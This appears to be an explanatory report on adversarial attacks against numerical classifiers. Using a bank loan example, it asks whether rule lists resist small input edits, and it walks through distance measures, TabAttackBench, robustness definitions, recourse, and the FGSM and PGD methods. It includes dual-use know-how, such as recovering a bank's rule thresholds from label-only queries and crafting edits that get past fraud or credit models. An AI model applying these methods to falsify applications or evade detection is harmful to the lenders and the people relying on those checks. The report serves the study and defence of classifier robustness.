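# Small input changes that flip numerical classifiers, and whether rule-based models resist them

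## Numerical classifiers, rule-based models and attacks on their inputs

A numerical classifier is a program that reads a row of numbers and assigns the case behind them to a category. Banks use such programs to approve or decline loans, payment companies to pick out fraud, and network administrators to separate ordinary connections from intrusions. With many of these classifiers, a small and well-chosen edit to the numbers is enough to change the category. A bank might, for instance, scale each applicant's figures so that they run from 0 to 1 and then apply these rules in order:

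```
IF debt > 0.60 THEN decline
ELSE IF income ≥ 0.40 AND late payments < 0.30 THEN approve
ELSE decline
```

For an applicant with debt 0.63, income 0.55 and late payments 0.10, the first condition holds and the answer is "decline". If the debt is 0.03 lower, at 0.60, the first condition fails, the second rule applies, and the answer becomes "approve". The answer is the same whether the applicant repaid that money or left it off the form. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of flip in fraud detection, where a model that catches a fraudulent payment of 100 euros might miss it at 101.

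### From a row of numbers to a decision

The row of numbers is a feature vector, and each number in it is a feature. The applicant above is the vector x = (0.63, 0.55, 0.10). Data that isn't numerical can also be converted into a feature vector. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues represented each PDF file as a vector of counts for about 100 keywords, and trained classifiers on these vectors to detect malicious software.

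Many classifiers then compute a single number from the vector, the score g(x), and compare it with a cut-off. The points where the score equals the cut-off form the decision boundary. A change to the input flips the answer when it moves the case across this boundary.

A linear scoring system computes a weighted sum of the features, g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the weights w and the constant b are fixed after training. For example, a bank could calculate 2 × income − 2 × debt − late payments and approve anyone who scores at least −0.20. The applicant above scores 1.10 − 1.26 − 0.10 = −0.26 and is rejected. With 0.03 less debt, the score rises by 0.06 to exactly −0.20, and the applicant is approved. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that these models deliberately leave out interactions, so a feature adds the same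 points whatever the other features are. Linear scoring systems are common in credit scoring and in hospitals, partly because people can calculate the scores with very little computing.

A neural network stacks such sums. Each unit in its hidden layer takes its own weighted sum of the features and passes the result through an S-shaped curve, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit then does the same with the results of the hidden units. For one hidden layer,

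g(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖzₖ + b), where zₖ = σ(Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ + bₖ).

A neural network can have a curved decision boundary, whereas a linear classifier's is always flat. This flexibility makes it hard to tell from the network's weights why it gave a particular answer.

### Models made of rules

The bank's three lines are a rule list. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule list as an ordered set of conditions, a prediction for each condition, and a default prediction for cases that meet none of them. The bank's list has two conditions, and the second joins two tests with AND. The first condition predicts "decline", the second predicts "approve", and the default is "decline".

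A decision tree arranges its tests as branches, and each path ends in a leaf that holds an answer. For example, a tree could test first whether debt exceeds 0.60, then whether income reaches 0.40, then whether late payments stay below 0.30. The rules in a rule set have no order. They all predict one class, and a case gets that class if at least one rule holds. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines a decision set as a collection of conditions plus a default class. When a program learns the rules from data, the default may be the most common class among the training records that no other rule covers, as in *RCProb* (2026).

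Rule lists, decision trees and rule sets can be converted into one another. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that every rule list is a one-sided tree, that listing the paths of a tree gives a rule list, and that the leaves of either form a rule set. The bank's policy fits in a single rule: approve if debt ≤ 0.60 AND income ≥ 0.40 AND late payments < 0.30, otherwise decline. The approved applicants fill a box in the space of the three features. The list, the tree and the set give every applicant the same answer, so the same edits flip the decision in all three. Robustness therefore depends on where the sides of the box lie, whichever format is used.

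The readability of a rule-based model also depends on its size. Vidal and Ferry find no consensus on what makes a model interpretable, but they do find broad agreement that people can follow rules, trees and scoring systems when these are small. A tree with thousands of leaves is still rule-based, but hardly anyone could check it by eye.

Two related models, random forests and XGBoost, appear often in the experiments. Both are tree ensembles, which combine many trees. A random forest averages the trees' outputs, while XGBoost, a popular program, adds them up. Even if each tree is legible, the combination of several hundred is not. Ensembles are often more accurate than single trees, though researchers disagree about how often. According to Vidal and Ferry, single trees rarely compete on complex prediction tasks. Rudin and colleagues hold that a fully optimised single tree can match ensembles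 and neural networks on many problems, and that most methods perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features. Both views can be right about different data, so a bank that chose short rules for robustness might lose accuracy on one dataset and none on the next.

Fuzzy rules replace yes-or-no conditions with conditions that hold to a degree. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) treats choosing between yes-or-no and fuzzy logic as one of several decisions in designing a rule-based classifier. In a fuzzy rule, "debt is high" might hold to degree 0 at a debt of 0.50 and degree 1 at 0.70, rising evenly in between, so the degree is 0.45 at 0.59 and 0.65 at 0.63. If the system declines whenever the degree is above 0.5, the answer still jumps at a debt of 0.60, even though the degree changes smoothly.

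### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a different answer. Write f(x) for the model's answer on x and δ for the list of changes, one per feature. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for some measure of size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The table applies the four measures in common use to the edit above and to the edit that a second applicant, at (0.63, 0.38, 0.10), would need for approval.

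| Distance | What it measures | Debt −0.03 | Debt −0.03 and income +0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.03 | 0.036 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With a budget of 0.03 the second applicant gets the loan under L∞ and fails to get it under L1 or L2. A claim that a model is robust means little until the distance and the budget are known. (None of the four registers whether an applicant could actually make the change, which matters a great deal with tables of this kind.)

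Some authors, including Dyrmishi and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues, compare the new answer with the true category of the case instead of with the model's earlier answer. The two definitions agree when there are only two classes and the model was originally right. When the model was originally wrong, the definition based on the true category counts even the unedited input as a success for the attacker.

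The minimal perturbation is the smallest change, measured by a stated distance, that flips the answer for a given input. For the first applicant it is 0.03 under L1, L2 and L∞, because debt must fall by that much to reach the rule's threshold. Finding it for longer lists of rules requires an algorithm. The minimal perturbation measures how sensitive the model is at that input, which is not quite what an attacker cares about. Biggio and colleagues observe that a defender can move the cut-off slightly to thwart an edit that barely crosses the boundary, so a careful attacker uses the rest of the allowed change to push the score further.

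Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest change within the budget. If a classifier judges 90 of 100 applicants correctly and permitted edits can flip 20 of those 90, its accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 70%. Papers also report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that end with a wrong answer. If the attacker tried only the 90 correct cases, that rate is 22%. Subtracting it from 100% gives 78% rather than the robust accuracy of 70%, so readers need to know which inputs were attacked. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that some researchers count predicted labels while others measure how far the model's class predictions move, and that tabular data lacks common evaluation standards.

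Robust accuracy also changes with ε. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recommend plotting performance against the maximum change allowed to the input, because a classifier that outperforms another on untouched data can do worse than it under attack. In the PDF experiment, this maximum was the number of keywords an attacker could add to a malicious file. With 5 to 10 added keywords, the attack almost always got past the linear classifier.

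### What the attacker can touch and see

This report covers evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a trained model. For example, a loan applicant might slightly misstate a figure on a form. The report does not cover poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model itself is faulty, as a fraudster does by planting false repayment records in a bank's data.

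Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses the model's inner workings, such as its weights or the text of its rules. A black-box attack only sends inputs and reads outputs, which may be scores or just labels such as "decline". Scores help the attacker more because they show whether an edit brought the case closer to the decision boundary, even when the label stayed the same.

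An attacker who sees only a model's labels can still learn a lot about it, and rules are a clear example. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a classifier made of yes-or-no conditions joined by AND. The attacker starts from one input that satisfies the rule and reverses each of its n features in turn. If reversing a feature changes the label, that feature is in the rule, so n queries recover the rule exactly. With numerical features the attacker must also find the thresholds, but repeatedly halving the search range does that quickly. Starting from an approved applicant and varying only debt, an attacker could locate the bank's limit of 0.60 to within 0.001 in ten queries. Keeping a short rule list secret therefore protects it only if the bank also restricts how many applications one person can try.

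More complex models are little more robust. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) tested label-only attacks on tabular models ranging from classical methods through ensembles to transformers (a type of neural network), and success rates were often above 95%. Attackers can also prepare their attacks on a copy of the model. When Biggio and colleagues hid the PDF classifier and had the attacker train a copy on just 100 files labelled by the original, evasion succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge.

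### Where the finding came from

The research began with spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied a filter that added up the evidence from each feature of an email and compared the total with a threshold. It computed the lowest-cost set of changes that would bring a spam message under the threshold, and called the result the "minimum cost camouflage", which is a minimal perturbation measured by cost instead of distance. Work on neural networks followed in 2013, when Biggio and colleagues published their attack and *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) coined the term "adversarial examples". The latter paper showed that changes too faint to see could make image classifiers fail. On handwritten digits, chosen changes with an average size of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) brought accuracy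 to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as strong left about half the digits correctly classified. Linear classifiers have the same problem, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out, although many readers took it for a defect of deep networks. Theorists are still working on the cause for image networks, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Tables of credit or network data have received less attention. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 53 studies that met the criteria of their review.

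### Are readable rules harder to flip?

The rest of this report is about whether rule-based models resist small input changes, and there are reasonable arguments for either answer. Rudin and colleagues write that logical models are known for their robustness to outliers. The bank's first rule, for example, treats a debt of 0.99 the same as a debt of 0.61, so one extreme value can't pull the answer with it as it can in a weighted sum. But the rule's result depends entirely on which side of 0.60 the debt falls, so an attacker who can choose the edit will target that threshold. Hsu and colleagues conclude that single sparse models, including rule lists, are fragile under attack.

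Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 the security researchers Šrndić and Laskov built a PDF malware detector with a curved decision boundary, attacked it, and got only 0.025% of malicious files past it. They suspected that the curved boundary protected the detector, but their attack was suited to linear models. After Biggio and colleagues designed an attack for curved boundaries, Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable. A rule list could also look safe because it was tested with an unsuitable attack. The attack Biggio and colleagues designed follows the slope of the classifier's score, and a yes-or-no rule has no slope. They left decision trees to future work.

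## What counts as a small change to a row of numbers

The bank's applicant got a loan because one number moved by 0.03. Whether that is a small change depends on what the number stands for. With images, researchers could call a change small if people couldn't see it. Every pixel is a number on the same fixed scale, often 0 to 255, so a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, as Dyrmishi and colleagues note.

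*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) applies one attack to a photograph of a sleeping koala and to a patient's record from a diabetes dataset. The attack changed the model's answer in both cases. The original and altered photographs look the same, but anyone who compares the original and altered records can see which numbers changed.

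A loan officer sees only the submitted record and has no original to compare it with. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) argue in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* that visual inspection is of little use for tables, because only an expert can tell a manipulated record from a genuine one, and an expert checks only some of the features. The expert may therefore miss a large edit to an obscure field, while a tiny edit that contradicts another field reveals the manipulation.

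### Units and scaling

The real units don't appear on the bank's scale from 0 to 1. Suppose debt runs from 0 to 50,000 euros, income from 0 to 100,000 euros, and late payments from 0 to 10. An applicant who owes 28,000 euros, earns 43,000 euros and has paid late twice passes the bank's three tests. Any one of three edits, perhaps a typing error, would change the approval to a refusal. The table gives the size of each edit on three scales. The last column assumes standard deviations (the typical spread around the average) of 10,000 euros for debt, 12,000 euros for income and one late payment.

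| Edit | Raw units | 0–1 scale | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt up by 2,000 euros | 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Income down by 3,000 euros | 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| One more late payment | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The first two edits must be a cent larger to cross the cut-off. The late-payment edit is the smallest in raw units, the income edit on the 0–1 scale, and the debt edit in standard deviations. Each edit changes only one feature, so its size is the same under L1, L2 and L∞, and which edit is smallest depends only on the scale.

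The 0–1 scale usually comes from min-max scaling, which sets the lowest value in the data to 0 and the highest to 1. One extreme record can therefore change how edits rank by size. If the bank added a person with a debt of 500,000 euros to its data, the 2,000-euro debt edit would shrink from 0.04 to 0.004 and become the smallest.

Rescaling doesn't change any of the bank's decisions. "Income ≥ 40,000" and "income ≥ 0.40" approve the same people, and so does the matching rule on a logarithmic scale. But even when a rule-based model gives identical answers on two scales, the smallest change that flips an answer can differ between them, so robustness figures from different papers are comparable only if the scaling matches.

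Percentiles avoid units. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026), a paper about helping rejected applicants, measures a change by how far it moves a person up or down the ranking. If 20% of applicants owe between 28,000 and 30,000 euros, moving from one of those amounts to the other counts as a change of 0.20. This scale can mislead if the ranking is smoothed, as it was in an earlier method. On Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, raising someone's capital gain from 0 to 1 then counted as a change of only 0.0003, because the smoothing had erased the cluster of people at zero. Nearly everyone appeared to be a small change away from a better answer, and Hossain and colleagues left that result out of their count.

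### Edits that could never happen

A small distance also doesn't guarantee that the changed row could exist. Nobody can change a date of birth or a blood group, so a realistic attack leaves such features alone. Other features take only certain values. Suppose a bank requires fewer than three late payments, and an applicant with otherwise good figures has three. Lowering the count to 2.99 would be enough for approval, a change of 0.001 on the bank's scale, but 2.99 rounds back to 3 and the refusal stands. The smallest realistic change is one whole payment, or 0.10, which is a hundred times as large.

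Categories cause a different problem. One-hot encoding, a common way to represent a category such as housing, gives each option its own column, with a 1 for the option that applies and a 0 for the rest. Switching from "rent" to "own" changes two columns by 1 each, so the L0 and L1 distances are both 2 and the L∞ distance is 1. An L∞ limit of 0.3 therefore rules out every real switch but allows a row that is 70% "rent" and 30% "own".

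Features can also depend on one another. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a total debt that must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. Suppose an applicant owes 31,500 euros, of which 27,000 is a mortgage and 4,500 is on cards. Lowering only the total to 30,000 flips the bank's decision, but the parts still add up to 31,500, so a one-line check would detect the mismatch. A consistent edit lowers the card debt to 3,000 as well. The L1 distance then doubles from 1,500 to 3,000 euros, L0 rises from 1 to 2, and L∞ stays at 1,500 euros.

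Some features are related less exactly than a sum and its parts. Itzhakev and colleagues contrast body mass index, which is calculated from height and weight, with an employee's performance rating, which might depend on peer feedback, client satisfaction and overtime. An attacker may not know all of these factors or how they combine. The researchers use regression models to reset the dependent features during the attack so that the row stays coherent.

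Attack programs can freeze some columns, round others and recompute totals, and newer attacks such as CAA (Constrained Adaptive Attack) build these constraints into the search. An evaluation that ignores the constraints makes a model look weaker than it is, because it counts flips that no applicant could cause.

### TabAttackBench and its four measures

He and colleagues list seven properties of a subtle edit to a table. Three concern the constraints above: immutable features, valid values and links between features. The other four can be computed from the data alone, and the same team built a benchmark on them. *TabAttackBench* defines these four as follows, with lower values meaning subtler edits.

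- Proximity is the L2 distance between the original row and the edited one.
- Sparsity is the share of features that changed, or L0 divided by the number of features.
- Deviation is the share of edited rows that are statistical outliers.
- Sensitivity divides each change to a numerical feature by that feature's standard deviation and adds up the results.

Sensitivity divides the change to a feature by that feature's standard deviation, so a change counts for more when the feature barely varies. A change of 0.03 counts as 3 if the standard deviation is 0.01, and as 0.1 if it is 0.30.

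Deviation relies on the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. For an edited row x̃,

MD = √((x̃ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x̃ − μ)),

where μ is the average row and Σ is a matrix that records how the features vary together. Suppose mortgage debt and total debt have a correlation of 0.9. A row that is one standard deviation above average on both has a squared distance of about 1. A row that is one above on mortgage and one below on total debt is just as far from the average in a straight line (in standard deviations), but its squared distance is 20. The usual outlier limit for two features is about 6, so only the second row stands out.

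The benchmark runs five attacks. Three of them, FGSM, BIM and PGD, keep the change to each number within an L∞ budget and push the model towards a wrong answer. The other two, DeepFool and C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner), look for the smallest L2 change that flips the answer. All five follow the slope of the model's score, and all four target models have such a slope. The models are logistic regression (a linear scoring system), an ordinary neural network and two transformers, with no trees or rule lists. The eleven datasets range from 569 breast cancer records to a million rows of particle physics data, and three of them mix numbers with categories. Min-max scaling puts the numbers between 0 and 1, and the L∞ budgets run from 0.01 to 1. A budget of 1 lets every number take any value in its range, so the change need not be small.

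He and colleagues found that L∞ attacks succeeded more often than L2 attacks but were less subtle. The L∞ attacks had higher success rates on Adult and on COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, while on an electricity dataset all five attacks had success rates close to 100% against three of the four models. On the purely numerical datasets, the L∞ attacks changed 80 to 100% of the features. On COMPAS, every row they produced was an outlier, compared with 22 to 51% for DeepFool and 6 to 9% for C&W. DeepFool performed best overall because it often combined a high success rate with subtle edits.

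The benchmark's set-up explains part of the gap. In the subtlety comparison, the L∞ attacks had a budget of 0.3, which let them move each number by up to 30% of its range, whereas DeepFool and C&W are designed to make the smallest change that flips the prediction. The benchmark also measures proximity as an L2 distance, which those two attacks minimise. Some of C&W's low scores come from failed attacks. Against logistic regression on one dataset, it changed almost no features, and an unchanged row gets the best possible subtlety score.

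The benchmark's combined score hides such cases because it is a harmonic mean of the four measures, which a single low value pulls down. An attack that gets 0.01 on one measure and the worst value, 1, on the other three scores 0.04 and looks subtler than an attack with 0.1 on all four. Some reported distances are also too large for the stated budget. If five features each change by at most 0.3, the straight-line distance can't exceed 0.67, but the benchmark reports 1.27 for PGD on a dataset with five features. These problems make the size of the finding harder to trust than its direction.

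The four measures miss whether a change is possible and whether it should affect the prediction, as the benchmark's introductory example shows. In a record from a German credit dataset, the loan grows from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, the term lengthens from 24 to 31.3 months, and the applicant's age falls from 64 to 58.6. The model's prediction changes from "no default" to "default". He et al. call these changes minor yet realistic, but a person's age cannot fall, and a loan almost twice as large may well justify a different prediction.

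### When the right answer changes too

Dyrmishi and colleagues raise the same problem with the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature changes, but the applicant is now a greater risk, so a refusal would be right. A definition of robustness therefore has to specify what the model should output for the changed row.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compare two definitions. Write c(x) for the right answer on x, f for the model as before, and call the set of all inputs within the perturbation budget of x the ball around x. A model is robust at x

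- in the constant-in-the-ball sense if f(z) = c(x) for every z in the ball;
- in the exact-in-the-ball sense if f(z) = c(z) for every z in the ball.

Under the first definition, the model must keep giving the answer that was right for the original row, while under the second it must give the right answer for each changed row, even if that answer is different.

Suppose the bank's debt limit of 0.60 is correct, meaning that among applicants who pass the other tests, those at or below the limit repay their loans and those above it don't. The budget is 0.03. The table applies both definitions to an applicant who repays some debt, one who hides some, and a third whose debt grows and whose bank has set its limit too high.

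| What happens | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball |
|---|---|---|
| Debt really falls from 0.63 to 0.60, and the bank approves | violated | satisfied |
| Debt stays at 0.63, the form shows 0.60, and the bank approves | violated | satisfied, if c judges the form |
| Debt rises from 0.59 to 0.62, and a bank with a limit of 0.65 still approves | satisfied | violated |

The constant version counts a deserved approval as a failure. The exact version handles the repayment correctly, but it also accepts the lie, because the honest and dishonest applicants submit the same row. Only information from outside the row, such as a bank statement, can distinguish the two applicants. In the third case, the model makes the opposite mistake by failing to react when it should, and the constant version does not count this as a failure. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) calls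 the two definitions "in some respects contradictory", and they disagree on each of these cases.

Other definitions address this problem. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes one that counts a change as adversarial only if the model's answer changes while the right answer stays the same, so the repayment no longer counts as an attack. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) adds a version based on motive. Someone who already deserves a loan has no reason to edit the form, so only undeserving applicants count as attackers. The paper also shows that several of these definitions agree when no permitted change alters the right answer. That assumption is fair for a photograph of a koala but fails for applicants near a correct cut-off.

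Most papers use the constant version, partly because it is easy to compute. It needs only the right answer for the original row, which the dataset contains, while the exact version needs right answers for rows nobody has observed. A bank knows whether a past borrower repaid, but it can't know whether the same borrower would have repaid with 1,500 euros less debt. Gourdeau and colleagues still prefer the exact version, because even a perfect model can fail under the constant one. Their extreme example is a rule that checks whether the number of "yes" answers among certain questions is odd or even. Changing any one of those answers changes the right result, so the perfect model is never robust under the constant version. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on rule lists, keeps the exact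 version because many of the inputs it covers lie close to the decision boundary.

This matters when interpreting robust accuracy, which follows the constant version. If the bank's rules were right about every applicant, and a change of 0.03 could flip the decision for 8% of them, accuracy would be 100% and robust accuracy 92%. The 8-point gap would reflect the share of applicants near the cut-off, not errors in the rules. A method that trains for robust accuracy might move a correct cut-off to a place where fewer applicants are near it.

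### Noise, shift and recourse

Random noise also changes a row slightly, but nobody chooses its direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) distinguishes it from an adversarial perturbation, which someone has to search for. Suppose each of the bank's three features has a random error, uniformly distributed between -0.06 and 0.06. The applicant at (0.63, 0.55, 0.10) gets approved only if the error lowers debt by at least 0.03, which happens 25% of the time. The applicant at (0.63, 0.38, 0.10) also needs an error that raises income by at least 0.02, and both happen together only 8% of the time. Deliberately chosen edits half as large as the maximum error get both applicants approved every time. Each additional condition that must flip makes random success less likely, so a rule list can pass a noise test easily and still be open to attack. Very strong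 noise can still flip predictions, and it reached a success rate of 66% in its best case in TabAttackBench, which includes noise as a baseline.

Distribution shift is a change in the population. If prices rise and everyone's debts grow by 5%, an applicant at 0.58 moves to 0.609, above the bank's limit of 0.60, and loses the loan. No one chose this change to cross the limit, and it has no set maximum size. The link between debt and repayment may also change, so that 0.60 is no longer the right limit. A guarantee against small edits to single rows doesn't cover that kind of change.

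Recourse is a real and affordable change that earns a rejected person a better decision. Mathematically it is almost the same as an attack. Hossain and colleagues treat a region of approved applicants as a box and calculate the cheapest way in by adding up the cost of bringing each feature within its limits. If cost equals distance on the bank's scale, this sum is the minimal perturbation under L1, so the applicant at (0.63, 0.38, 0.10) pays the same 0.05 as an attacker would. Features that can't change stay fixed, and others may move in only one direction. (Costs of this kind can also go into training, to make an attacker's edits expensive.)

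CERBO does this for gradient-boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost. It goes through the trees one at a time, shrinks the box to a region the applicant can still reach, and adds up the lowest score each tree could give there. If the total is positive, the model approves every reachable point in the box, so moving to the one that is easiest to reach is proven to result in approval.

Hossain and colleagues write that "recourse reverses the quantifier". A refusal is robust if every permitted change within a given budget leaves it in place, while recourse requires that at least one such change overturn it. For the same budget and permitted changes, exactly one of these holds for any applicant a bank rejects. On FICO, a credit dataset of 9,871 people, with a total budget of 10 percentile points, a search found recourse for 9% of those whom an ordinary XGBoost model rejected. With CERBO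 the figure was 91%, and accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 71.9%. If faking the changes uses no more of the budget than making them, the same 91% could also get approved by lying.

The solution is to treat the two kinds of change differently, for example by asking for proof that a debt is gone. But proof isn't always enough. Hossain and colleagues point out that a change that reverses the decision need not improve the outcome the model predicts. An applicant could clear 1,500 euros of card debt with an unrecorded loan from a relative. The card statement would be genuine and the bank would approve the application, though the applicant would still owe the same amount.

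## Why small changes flip linear models and neural networks

A rejected applicant whose bank uses a linear scoring system can spread the needed change over several features instead of changing one by 0.03. Under the earlier score, 2 × income − 2 × debt − late payments, the applicant at (0.63, 0.55, 0.10) was 0.06 short of the cut-off. Lowering debt by 0.012, raising income by 0.012 and lowering late payments by 0.012 raises the score by 0.024 + 0.024 + 0.012 = 0.06. Late payments can't actually fall by a tenth of a payment, but if that feature stays fixed, the other two changes only grow to 0.015 each, or €750 less debt and €1,500 more income.

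### The worst change to a linear score

Write the score as g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, with b chosen so that the cut-off is 0. A change δ then moves the score by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Under an L∞ budget, each δⱼ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. An attacker who wants a higher score therefore adds ε to every feature with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every feature with a negative one. Each feature contributes ε|wⱼ|, the most it can, and the total is

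ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

To lower the score, the attacker reverses all the signs. The case reaches the cut-off when ε‖w‖₁ equals |g(x)|, so the minimal perturbation under L∞ is |g(x)|/‖w‖₁, which is 0.06/5 = 0.012 for the applicant. The attacker needs only the weights to calculate this, and anyone can look them up for a published formula such as the M-score, a test for manipulated company accounts.

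The other distances give similar formulas. Under L1, the minimal perturbation changes only the feature with the largest weight, so its size is |g(x)| divided by that weight, which is 0.06/2 = 0.03. This is the debt edit from the start of the report. Under L2, the size is |g(x)| divided by ‖w‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.06/3 = 0.02.

The gap between a chosen change and a random one widens as the number of features grows. Suppose a fraud model uses 20 standardised features (each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), every weight is either 0.2 or −0.2, and ε = 0.1. The chosen change moves the score by 0.1 × 20 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the signs are random, each feature adds or subtracts 0.02 and most of these contributions cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √20, or about 0.09. The chosen change is therefore √20, or about 4.5, times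 as large as a typical random one, although every feature moves by 0.1 in both. Random signs would match the attacker's choice about once in a million tries. For n weights of equal size, the ratio is √n, and it falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates.

The number of cases a shift of 0.4 can flip depends on how widely the scores are spread. If the 20 features are unrelated and the scores form a bell curve around the cut-off, their standard deviation is about 0.9. Chosen changes can then flip about 35% of cases, while random ones flip about 3%. But if all the features rise and fall together in the direction of their weights, the standard deviation is 4, and chosen changes can flip only 8% of cases. Columns in real tables are often correlated, so a bank can't work out how exposed it is from the weights alone.

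*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gave this derivation in 2014 and stressed that the effect grows with the number of features. If the average size of a weight is m and there are n features, the score moves by εmn, even though no single feature changes by more than ε. The paper tested logistic regression, a linear scoring system, on telling handwritten 3s from 7s. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

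Making a linear model harder to flip requires changing the relative sizes of its weights. Shrinking them all equally doesn't help, because halving every weight and the constant also halves the score, which leaves the minimal perturbation unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues trained linear digit classifiers with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. As the penalty grew, the average change needed to bring accuracy to zero rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but the error rate on untouched digits also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

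### Following the slope of a network

A neural network has no single weight for debt or income, because the effect of each feature depends on the others. At any given input, though, one can work out how fast the score rises as each feature rises. This list of slopes is the gradient, ∇g(x). For very small changes,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ,

so the gradient takes the place of the weights, and the worst change within ε moves the score by roughly ε‖∇g(x)‖₁. For the network with one hidden layer described earlier, the slope for feature j is

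g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ zₖ(1 − zₖ) vₖⱼ.

Every factor comes from numbers the network computes anyway. Backpropagation, which calculates slopes during training, gives the gradient for all features in one pass.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

Here L is the loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from the right answer. FGSM moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. It assumes that the slopes at x hold throughout the permitted box. For logistic regression, the signs of the slopes stay the same, so FGSM finds the worst change exactly. For a curved score, it gives only a guess, though often a good one. At a budget of 0.25, FGSM made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

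Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates the slopes as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated it as the standard way to search for the worst change. Each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ))),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the budget.

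Suppose that near the rejected applicant, a network's score is −2 × debt − 4 × |income − 0.60|, which peaks at an income of 0.60. The cut-off is −1.20, the budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.04.

| Point | Debt | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.55 | −1.46 |
| FGSM | 0.53 | 0.65 | −1.26 |
| PGD, step 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −1.22 |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.55 | 0.63 | −1.22 |
| PGD, step 3 | 0.53 | 0.59 | −1.10 |

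FGSM sees that more income helps at 0.55 and jumps past the peak, so the refusal stands. PGD overshoots a little at step 2, turns back, and wins approval at step 3. (That step would have taken debt to 0.51, but the projection returns it to 0.53.)

PGD still depends on slopes leading to a point about as bad as any in the box. If the loss has several peaks, it could stop at a low one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at different points, but their final losses were nearly equal. They conjectured from this that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated worse points could exist, so a model that withstands PGD has passed a hard test but has not been proven robust.

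The same paper uses PGD for adversarial training, which fits the model to attacked inputs instead of the originals. Training chooses the parameters θ to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where y is the right answer and the maximum is over all permitted δ. Networks trained this way correctly classified 89% of attacked digits and 46% of attacked colour photographs.

### Explanations from 2013 to 2019

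The derivation shows that small changes can add up, but researchers disagreed about whether they do so in deep networks. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely finds, which would explain why noise does so little harm. The same paper also reported that plain linear classifiers were easy to flip, and that an edit computed for one network sometimes fooled another trained on different images. Both results fit the pocket explanation less well. In particular, pockets that arise from one network's quirks shouldn't appear in the same place in another.

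A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued the reverse, that networks are too linear because designers choose nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. When an image was moved steadily in the FGSM direction, the wrong answers filled one long stretch instead of scattered pockets. Averaging twelve networks hardly helped, since attacks aimed at the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of digits. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, which would make sense if the network had learned something close to the linear classifier.

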